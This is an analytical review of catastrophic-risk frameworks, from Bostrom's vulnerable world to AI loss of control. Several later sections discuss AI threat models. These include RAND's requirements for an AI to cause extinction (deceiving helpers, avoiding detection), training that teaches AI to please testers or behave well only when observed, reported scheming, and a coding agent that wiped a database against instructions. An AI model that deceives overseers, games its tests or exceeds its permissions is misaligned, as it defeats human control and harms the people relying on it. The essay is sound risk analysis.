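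Changing people's motives would help even less against easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation. The critical number could be one or many thousands, and halving the residual makes a difference only if that number lies between the group's old size and its new one. If each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the critical number, a halving covers about 0.3 of one range. The chance that it matters is then about 10% if the uncertainty spans three such ranges, and about 5% if it spans six. The risk is therefore not proportional to the threat, measured here by the number of potential attackers.

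Bostrom therefore concentrates on policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. A global authority could forbid governments to use the most dangerous weapons and send inspectors to check. Some dangers would require both measures. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its citizens, and somebody would have to compel the states that refused. Neither measure would do much about an accident that well-coordinated leaders failed to foresee.

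Bostrom acknowledges that such powers would be dangerous. Despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its way of life. If a bad ideology captured a world government, nobody might ever get the chance to show that something else worked better. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he offers some replies. Engineers might be able to design the system so that nobody could use it without the consent of several independent bodies. A careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. And even if the system made tyranny somewhat more likely overall, he thinks the protection might be worth that risk.

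The last reply is the weakest, given his own definitions. His threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas a permanent global tyranny could be an existential catastrophe. A government that built the system to prevent a billion deaths might replace a catastrophic risk with an existential one. That looks more worthwhile if the black ball could cause extinction, but the argument then depends on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom defines but mostly leaves aside.

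Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian state could co-opt such a system. They also reject the defence that Bostrom was only speculating, because he published the argument in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. They think nobody should assume the risk is acceptable until people with different moral views have deliberated about it.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before adopting the remedies, as a more moderate critic might prefer. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, he says, while somebody could turn a newly published laboratory result into instructions for mass destruction within days. He adds that the superpowers kept most of their nuclear weapons for decades, although everyone could see the danger. One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave it largely unused, though he concedes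 that this too could make oppression more likely.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the urn itself, because independent random draws leave no room for one invention to make later ones safer. If every invention has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of getting through 5,000 of them without drawing one is under 1%. But if each invention also makes the next one 1% less likely to be a black ball, the chance of never drawing one is about 90%, however many inventions follow. Bostrom admits that the urn is a simplification. He allows that protective technologies can close a vulnerability, and that people may have some idea of a ball's colour before they draw it. The outcome then depends on whether protection develops fast enough, which the urn cannot show.

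### Fragility without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, adds a fifth kind of vulnerable world. He argues that a civilisation could collapse without inventing anything terrible, because useful technologies come to depend on one another. Unless strong forces counteract this, the system may become so fragile that some shock is almost certain to bring it down.

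He starts with a simple model. Suppose that a system stops working if any one of its N parts fails, and that part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The chance that the system fails is then

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a system that needs three parts has about a 3% chance of failing, and one that needs 100 has about a 63% chance. Manheim compares an old family farm, which depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern one, which may also need satellite navigation, specialised chips and remote servers. A farmer whose plough broke could often borrow a neighbour's, but modern farmers who all use the same server would lose it at the same time.

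Failures of this kind coincide because firms tend to buy from the cheapest and most efficient supplier. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but after the 2011 Japanese tsunami they learned that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim thinks that firms will keep investing too little in resilience. A company that fails can lose only what it has, however much its failure harms others, so it has no financial reason to protect them. Moderate investment could even make matters worse, because if small failures become rare, people may build a much more complex system before they learn from the next failure how fragile it is.

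In Manheim's hypothesis, a collapse, as opposed to a breakdown, requires three further conditions. People must be unable to go back to simpler technology. Failures must be rare enough for systems to outgrow anyone's ability to maintain or replace them. And failures must either spread from one system to another or have a common cause. Each condition is plausible, but all three must hold at once, and Manheim's examples are mostly of disruptions that ended. Manheim thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical, and points out that computer networks are not especially fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. This suggests that people can prevent fragility when they have enough reason to, so collapse may be less inevitable than the hypothesis implies.

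Manheim agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and governing it globally could help, but his other remedies differ from Bostrom's. Catching malicious people or changing people's motives would not prevent failures that nobody intends, such as the collapse of a fragile supply chain. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that increase resilience and considering, for each new technology, what would happen to everything that relies on it if it failed. Global governance could also add to the problem, since Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure.

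### Cremer and Kemp's case against lists of hazards

Cremer and Kemp argue that the leading texts on existential risk equate risk with hazard. Climate scientists and disaster researchers were already assessing vulnerability, exposure and the harm that responses can do as well. Cremer and Kemp think researchers should ask how much climate change, for example, adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the weaknesses of the world in which it happens, rather than whether it would kill everyone.

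Their example of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere shows the difference. The spraying would cool the planet and does not look like a global catastrophe on its own. But if a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption stopped it for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years. An analyst who lists war and the spraying separately could easily miss the combination, which might be worse than either. Similarly, a list that includes only the largest volcanic eruptions leaves out smaller ones that could do enormous damage by striking critical infrastructure.

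Cremer and Kemp also think that the search for "the one hazard to kill them all" rewards speculation. It is easier to tell a complete story of extinction about an unbuilt technology than about climate change, because less evidence exists to contradict it. Even estimates that seem to rest on hard facts can hide an assumption about vulnerability. Cremer and Kemp note, for example, that low estimates of the extinction risk from natural hazards assume that people today are exactly as vulnerable as people were in the Palaeolithic.

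Their third criticism concerns technological determinism, the belief that people will inevitably develop whatever technology is possible. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, there seems to be little point in trying to avoid exposure to it, and all that seems to matter is whether a safer technology arrives first. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments have sometimes held back from developing a technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the military use of such methods and seems to have curtailed research on them. But one treaty is only modest evidence that states would give up a technology they expected to bring much greater wealth or power.

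Some of this criticism does not fit Bostrom's 2019 paper. In it, he traces the danger to weak policing and weak global governance rather than to any particular hazard, and he advises scientists to avoid certain kinds of research. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Cremer and Kemp also criticise, does consider indirect routes to catastrophe. He uses the term "risk factors" for disasters that make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this, but doubt that anyone understands society well enough to separate direct and indirect causes so neatly.

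The complaint about speculation is also less damaging than it seems. Evidence about a technology that nobody has built will inevitably be limited, and researchers can't wait for more if the first serious failure could be irrecoverable. Cremer and Kemp accept that some speculation is unavoidable, and they do not want people to stop studying hazards. They write that a fuller assessment would be harder to carry out but more accurate. It would certainly find more routes to catastrophe, but it is harder to establish whether its estimates would be better, because nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, whichever method produced it.

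## Whether a vulnerability is a flaw or a necessary condition

Liu, Lauta and Maas's list of vulnerabilities includes missiles on alert, which a government could stand down, and the need for air, which no government could remove. "Vulnerability" can therefore mean a flaw or a necessary condition. A flaw is a defect the asset would be better without, such as a bug in a hospital's mail program. A necessary condition is something the asset can't exist or function without, such as oxygen for a person or electricity for a hospital.

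An analyst can distinguish a flaw from a necessary condition by imagining the system without it. The mail program would work at least as well without the bug, but the hospital would stop working without electricity. An engineer can simply repair a flaw, whereas a hospital can only protect its power supply, duplicate it or make it less critical, for example by burying the cable, buying a generator or keeping paper charts.

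Many flaws are faults in how a need was met. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan needed cooling even after shutdown, which was a necessary condition that no repair could have changed. The flaw was that most of their backup generators stood in basements, where the tsunami of March 2011 flooded them.

A condition is also necessary only for some purpose and over some period. A hospital building will stand for years without electricity, though nobody can operate in it for long. People die within minutes without oxygen, but they can last days without water and weeks without food, which gives rescuers more time to restore the supply.

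### Catastrophes classified by what they disrupt

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, start from humanity's needs, whereas most lists of global catastrophes name hazards. They call a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". Their critical systems run from physical conditions such as a stable climate, through cells and bodies, to ecosystems and technology such as food supply and health care. The later systems depend on the earlier ones. Failures in cells or bodies kill people directly, whereas food supply and health care keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks.

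Avin and colleagues describe each catastrophe by the critical system it disrupts, the way the damage spreads, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Their scheme would apply to a large asteroid strike as follows.

1. Critical system: dust blocks sunlight for so long that harvests fail and people can't make up the shortfall, so the global food system breaks down.
2. Spread: the asteroid lands in one place, but the air carries its dust around the world. If the dust stayed in one region, the others could send food.
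3. Prevention failure: nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid.

Needs appear in the first step of this scheme, and most flaws appear in the last, where Avin and colleagues include short-sighted individuals, badly designed institutions and weak international cooperation. They point out that before the Fukushima accident the same Japanese authorities supervised and promoted nuclear power. The last step also separates cases that a list of hazards would group together. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases might harm the body in the same way, and spread through the same airports, as one that starts with a laboratory leak. The remedies would differ, because better monitoring of animals would not prevent a leak.

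The scheme is most useful when different hazards disrupt the same system. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have little in common as hazards, and different experts study them. But all three could darken the sky and starve people, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them. People would still need to eat, but they would depend less on sunlight. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that helps against several hazards is not automatically better value, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard also matter.

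Every entry in the scheme depends on a limit beyond which a system fails, and Avin and colleagues leave identifying those limits to later research. Until the limits are known, a planner knows that harvests matter but not how many failed harvests would be too many.

### The RAND study of extinction

Avin and colleagues focused mainly on catastrophes that some people would survive. Extinction is harder to bring about, because someone or something has to deprive every group of people on Earth of something it needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction requires its own analysis. Evidence that AI could cause a war or a financial collapse does not show that nobody would survive. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, adapt and survive would all fail.

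In 2025 three RAND researchers examined whether AI could kill everyone. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes their work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. To do this, they worked through three means an AI might use, considering only whether it could succeed, not whether it would want to. Some of the verdicts below come from RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

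| Means | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle to killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and their soot would block less light than the dinosaurs' asteroid did |
| Engineered pathogens | Could not rule extinction out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
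| Geoengineering with powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Somebody would have to make a few hundred megatons of the gases without anyone stopping it |

A large population helps protect humanity from extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of eight billion people, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. If the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly, however, a town of 10,000 would have only one, which would make recovery harder. Whole communities that had avoided infection would have a much better chance, which is why RAND considered isolated groups the main obstacle to extinction. It also concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100%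 lethal.

Dispersal protects people because if war or disease destroys one population, others remain. It fails when every population depends on the same thing, such as the atmosphere. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, such as the poles, but RAND found that enough of the stronger greenhouse gases would leave none. The quantity required is less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, and the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years.

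RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed, and would fail if it lacked any of them.

- It would need the objective of causing extinction, since none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.
- It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
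- It would need to keep working after the people who maintain its power supply and data centres had died.

The last requirement is a necessary condition for the AI itself to keep running. An AI that started a pandemic today would soon lose its electricity, probably before it could find the survivors. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI systems capable of scheming and deception.

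Critics at the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, object that RAND assumed too short a struggle. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, they argue that an AI in control of the world could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides, and then take as long as it needed to find the survivors. Numbers and dispersal would then be much weaker protection, since they mainly help people outlast a single attack. This is a good criticism of the reassurance people tend to take from RAND's findings, but it assumes that the AI already has control, which is roughly what RAND's second and third requirements describe. RAND and its critics therefore disagree less about how many people would survive a plague than about how an AI could gain that control.

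RAND's list is also incomplete because it covers three known means, one at a time. The Sociable quotes the team's warning that an attacker might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a plague. The team added that a small surviving population could easily succumb to the next natural catastrophe. The finding that nuclear war alone would not cause extinction is fairly strong, but the study can't rule out other routes.

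### Institutions that need people

An AI that can't run without human engineers has a reason to keep some alive. The same reasoning applies to governments and companies, which depend on workers, taxpayers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is partly why institutions serve people at all. A government's need for taxpayers makes it vulnerable, because they might rebel or leave, but the same need protects the taxpayers. AI could remove that protection without attacking anyone.

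1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People influence these institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the institutions can't work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
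5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. For example, a company that has grown rich through automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

This could happen without any AI system seeking power or even breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls although they may be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. People could therefore live comfortably for some time while losing the ability to protect themselves later.

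The argument is clearest for the state. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If automated companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting or repressing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources and tend to be less accountable to their people.

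The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and allow them little political power, but pay them generous benefits. Rich democracies also support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. Governments have other reasons to look after people, including votes, family ties and sympathy. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and no country has yet had to sustain such support when hardly anyone's work was needed. Even oil states still rely on human soldiers and officials.

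*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed objections. One is that people who lose their wages would still have their property. If machines do all the work, all income goes to the machines' owners, who by default will be human. Even if AI systems earned their own money, a government could tax it and give the proceeds to people. Wealthy people could also still influence culture by deciding which films and news to pay for, even if AI produced most of them. A few people would probably become very powerful, but humanity would not lose all its power.

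That objection is convincing against the claim that everyone would lose influence, but much less convincing against the claim that most people would. The essay accepts that governments would have less incentive to serve citizens whose labour had no value. Most people own little capital, and being at someone's mercy might matter more to them than whether they were at the mercy of AI systems or a few hundred owners. Those who do own capital rely on courts and police to protect it, and these belong to the state whose motives are in question.

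Another question in the essay is why the few people at the top, such as the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of AI companies, would let competition disempower them too. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The essay's guess is that a future in which all humans lose power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In the essay's strongest version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, there are perhaps 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and people who hand over more decisions to them outcompete those who hold back. Customers come to prefer AI that plays down the danger.

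Another objection is that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, because well-aligned AI might serve people's interests better than people do. Sienicki and Sienicki count delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost every realistic means of reversing it, which offers a way to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. A patient who lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation can choose another surgeon next time. The essay adds that a gradual process would give people time to notice and respond. This is true at first, but some of the usual ways of responding (voting, striking and withholding taxes) would stop working as the process went on.

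People might also lose influence while they still have jobs. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams have largely handed over their judgement to AI, their work may reflect human values less and less, even where an institution still needs a person to sign it.

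### How much protection being needed gives

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to estimate when dependence protects people. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI doesn't care about people, so it gives them a share only if it gains by doing so. Let D be the fraction of its output that it would lose without human cooperation, and C the fraction that people could destroy if negotiations failed. Let S be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. They can reach that standard only if

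D + C > S

Suppose that AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them (S = 0.2). If the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, it does better by giving them that fifth. If it would lose only 10%, it will not give them the fifth unless people could destroy more than another 10%. As the AI's total output grows, any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of it, so threats deter the AI less unless the threatened damage grows too. Once D and C are both near zero, people keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them or has no use for what they own.

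Satisfying the condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI in a strong bargaining position might give people just enough to keep them working. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Dependence therefore protects people who control something scarce, such as the supply of advanced chips, much better than it protects ordinary workers. This fits the essay's prediction that power would become concentrated.

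Mohseni's model assumes, but does not show, that AI will depend less on people as it improves. Mohseni accepts that this might not happen if new tasks for people kept appearing. In a historical parallel, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles. People start from a stronger position than horses, which could not vote or own farms, but the example shows that past usefulness gives little protection.

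### One word for two things

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, define vulnerabilities as "aspects of humanity and the systems we rely on" that leave people open to harm from hazards. The definition covers both a badly run laboratory and the need to breathe. A sceptic could object that a term this broad explains nothing. Everyone who has died lacked something they needed, so an analyst can always find a vulnerability after the event. The concurrence claim would then be true by definition, as it is on Cardona's account.

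The objection is right about the word "vulnerability" when it is used on its own. At Lake Nyos, for example, a need that everyone shared can't explain why some people died and others did not. Saying that humanity is vulnerable because it needs food also doesn't help a government decide what to do.

A defender can reply that needs and flaws call for different remedies. Someone who mistakes a need for a flaw will look for a repair that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake is to accept a flaw that could be fixed, as planners at Fukushima would have done if they had treated flooded generators as an unavoidable part of nuclear power. Naming the need can also be more informative than calling people vulnerable. RAND's finding about greenhouse gases depends on one need that all people share and can't meet separately. A planner who knew only that people were vulnerable would have no reason to expect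 dispersal, which works against bombs, to fail against greenhouse gases.

The reply supports distinguishing flaws from necessary conditions better than it supports using one word for both. An analyst who writes "vulnerability" in a report should say whether somebody could remove it, though this is sometimes unclear. RAND's imagined AI has to persuade people to help it, and their willingness to trust a plausible message seems partly a flaw, because training might make them less gullible. But some trust is necessary, because no company, army or hospital could function if its members checked every instruction they received. An organisation could only limit what any one trusted person or machine was able to do.

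## Whether advanced AI is a threat, a vulnerability or both

An AI system could be a tool that makes an attacker more capable, a weak point that an attacker exploits, or the attacker itself. Researchers have described AI in all three ways and recommend different remedies as a result.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger, and a threat as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability". A vulnerability is susceptibility to a hazard's damaging effects, or anything that increases that susceptibility. By these definitions, an AI system that makes dangerous mistakes is a hazard. It would become a threat if it deliberately exploited a vulnerability, for example by deceiving a careless supervisor to gain more power.

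One analysis of AI risk multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster researchers do, although the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, reduces the hazard. Monitoring, such as looking for hidden behaviour, reduces exposure. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Work on the institutions around AI can reduce all three.

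The list covers both security and safety, as Khlaaf distinguishes them, because robustness research often protects a model from attackers and alignment research protects people from harm the model might cause.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the risk by people's ability to cope. As in the disaster formulas, this makes the risk infinite when that ability is zero, as it might be if people lost control of a powerful AI. Their measure of reliability in "nines" is more useful for comparing two designs. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, each extra nine multiplies the expected wait by ten.

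### AI as a tool and as an actor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the TVC formula to AI as a rough guide, not a literal equation. The federation is a US think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, funded the work.

Where AI belongs in the formula depends on what kind of technology it is. Some people think its promise is largely illusory, and worry about fraud and wasted investment. Others see AI as a "normal technology", as powerful as electricity but manageable in similar ways. A third group expects AI to become an "autonomous power" that may escape human control. The Federation of American Scientists mainly uses the second and third views.

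If AI is a normal technology, it affects both threats and vulnerabilities, but the actor behind a threat is still a person, a group or a state. Threat is intent multiplied by capability, and AI mostly raises the capability. A criminal can use it to write thousands of emails, each tailored to its victim, or to search a network for flaws that would once have taken an expert to find. AI can also influence intent. An officer who receives an AI-generated list of possible targets still chooses among them, but the list affects which ones seem urgent. AI creates vulnerabilities too, because an enemy can corrupt the data a model learns from, and tired operators may accept the model's output without checking.

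If AI systems become autonomous, they might have goals that conflict with those of the people running them. The usual argument is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, because a system with almost any ambitious goal would do better with more money and computing power, and would fail if somebody switched it off. Such a system would be the threat, and the vulnerability would be whatever allowed it to develop and act. The Federation of American Scientists finds weaknesses of this kind at three stages.

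1. Training: developers reward something they can measure, such as answers that testers rate highly, because they can't directly measure what they want, such as honest answers. A capable system may learn to please the testers instead.
2. Oversight: a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. If developers reward it for passing, they may be teaching it to hide its faults.
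3. Deployment: an AI system is more useful with passwords, memory, tools and permission to act. The same access lets a badly behaved system do more damage.

The federation compares such a system to an insider, who already has the keys and knows the building. The comparison fits the third stage well but the first two less well, because a company that hires a thief is seldom the reason he became one, whereas an AI developer's own mistakes could give the system both its harmful goals and its access.

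### Why the line between the factors blurs

AI makes it harder to separate threats from vulnerabilities, partly because a vulnerability such as poor oversight could create a threat, rather than just expose people to an existing one. The new threat could then create further vulnerabilities, for instance by leaving itself hidden ways back into the computers it works on.

AI can also cause harm with no single source. Several systems that each work as intended can produce a bad result together, as when trading programs reacted to one another and caused sudden price swings. The Federation of American Scientists relates this to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow argued that accidents are to be expected in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. An analyst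 investigating such an accident may find many weaknesses and several small faults, but no attacker.

Other researchers have found that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres, run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their staff look for small signs of trouble, learn from near misses and can stop work when something seems wrong. These habits may be harder to maintain with AI, because people often can't see why a system did something, it may act before they can respond, and several companies may share responsibility for it.

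None of this contradicts the claim that risk requires both a threat and a vulnerability. If careless training in January produces a hostile system in June, an analyst in June can still call the system the threat and the company's loose access controls the vulnerability. The two terms remain usable as long as the analyst specifies which moment they describe. However, the threat and the vulnerability are not independent, because better oversight reduces both the chance that a hostile system exists and the chance that it succeeds.

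### A state of vulnerability

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide the risk differently in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They say society is in a "state of vulnerability" once an advanced AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control. Loss of control then follows if there is a catalyst, which they compare to the spark that sets off a bomb.

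The catalyst is either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system simply goes wrong. For example, when users asked some of OpenAI's early language models about an odd string of letters that had almost never appeared in training, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

Security analysts count capability and intent together as the threat. Stix and colleagues instead count the AI's capability as part of the vulnerability, which leaves only the misdirected goal or the fault as the trigger. This suits their aim of finding steps regulators can take now. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or at what level, but a company can decide today what its AI system is allowed to use.

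They also use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, which they call strict loss of control. The other eight were "bounded", meaning people could eventually contain the damage, perhaps at great cost. A bounded event must cost at least about $1.4 billion, a limit they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. They call anything smaller a "deviation", such as a recent case in which a coding agent wiped a live database after its users told it to change nothing.

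### Whether a catalyst is bound to arrive

Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society could avoid a threat of losing control for ever. They reason as follows.

1. AI systems will keep improving, and competition will push companies and governments to give them more access. Society will therefore probably reach a state of vulnerability.
2. After that, people keep control without relying on safeguards only if no catalyst ever arrives.
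3. Even if researchers solve alignment, nobody can show in advance that a system will never malfunction.
4. Systems and their uses keep changing, so each new deployment is another "roll of the dice".

They conclude that society should avoid the state of vulnerability if it can. Otherwise it would have to keep the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do.

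The first step is plausible, but whether repeated rolls make disaster nearly certain depends on the odds. Suppose 1,000 AI systems have this kind of access for ten years. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of a catalyst every year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catalyst is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it is about 1%. Making each system 1,000 times less likely to produce a catalyst would therefore make an almost certain event unlikely, but having 1,000 times as many systems would make it almost certain again.

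A constant chance of failure adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. But the chance may fall as engineers learn from mistakes, and the total chance can then stay small, as in the criticism of Bostrom's urn. Failures also may not be independent, because copies of the same model share its faults. If there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, running 1,000 copies does not make misalignment much more likely, but if the model is misaligned, all the copies might fail together.

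The third step also proves less than it seems. Some malfunction is almost certain, but most malfunctions would not cause loss of control, even in a system with extensive access. If a model running a power station gave the wrong definition of a word, the error would do no harm. A catalyst has to be a malfunction that acts through the system's access, just as a threat has to match a vulnerability.

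Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. They point out that most of the pathways they map end in loss of control, but the number of pathways does not show how likely each one is. They also appeal to the precautionary principle that people who can't prove something is safe should act as if it were dangerous. That rule is sensible where a failure could be irreversible, but it does not show how likely failure is. Their prediction is much more convincing for bounded losses than for extinction. Over several decades, at least one of many thousands of powerful systems could easily do $1.4 billion of damage, whereas extinction would require everything on RAND's list of what an AI would need to kill everyone.

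### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI. In a well-known thought experiment by Bostrom, such an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and kills people so that they can't switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

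AI is clearly the threat under the decisive hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI is mainly a cause of vulnerability, and the final shock might be unrelated to it. This hypothesis differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people can lose their influence without any breakdown.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

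The scenario shows how separate harms could make one another worse, but its final shock is large. A report by the research organisation GovAI, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A simultaneous attack on three continents could be worse still, and would badly damage even a healthy society. To support the accumulative hypothesis, a scenario would need a smaller shock that a healthy society could survive but a weakened one could not.

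Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier collapses did not end humanity by arguing, much as Liu and colleagues did, that the modern world is far more interconnected. Kasirzadeh's example is the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects, but most economies recovered from the pandemic.

A steady stream of incidents would not establish the hypothesis either. According to RAND (2026), damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build AI into complex systems. Whether the damage accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience and incidents remove five a year. Its resilience holds steady if repairs restore five units a year, but runs out after a century if they restore only four. Small failures might even increase resilience, if they prompt people to improve their defences before a large one.

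### An AI agent on a power grid

Suppose an electricity company puts an AI agent in charge of part of a regional grid. The agent forecasts demand, tells power stations how much to generate, and can open and close the switches that connect different districts. One winter evening it cuts off three districts. The sudden change overloads other lines, and the blackout spreads to the whole region. How we explain the blackout, and what remedy we propose, depends on whether we treat the agent as a threat, a vulnerability or both.

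| Account | Likely explanation | Role of the AI agent | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | The agent had a dangerous goal or could not handle an unusual situation | A hazard, or a threat if it meant to exploit a weakness | Better alignment, monitoring and robustness |
| Federation of American Scientists, normal technology | Hackers fed the agent false readings | A tool and a weak point | Keep attackers out and check the agent's data |
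| Federation of American Scientists, autonomous power | The agent had learned to hide a harmful goal from its testers | A threat that weak oversight produced | Better training and testing, limited access and a reliable way to stop it |
| Stix and colleagues | A fault or a misdirected goal acted as the catalyst | Part of a state of vulnerability | Take away permissions the agent does not need |
| Kasirzadeh, decisive | A superintelligent AI seized the grid as a resource | A threat | International control of the most advanced AI |
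| Kasirzadeh, accumulative | An ordinary error hit a region that was already fragile | One of several causes of vulnerability | Watch for harms that build up across different sectors |

Stix and colleagues offer the company the most specific advice. They distinguish an affordance, which a system is technically able to use, from a permission, which is what the system is allowed to do with that affordance. The agent's connection to the switches is an affordance, and its authority to open them is a permission. The company should ask whether the agent needs either one for forecasting and scheduling. If not, the agent could recommend changes and leave an engineer to make them. The company should also consider whether a more capable agent might persuade the engineer to give it more authority.

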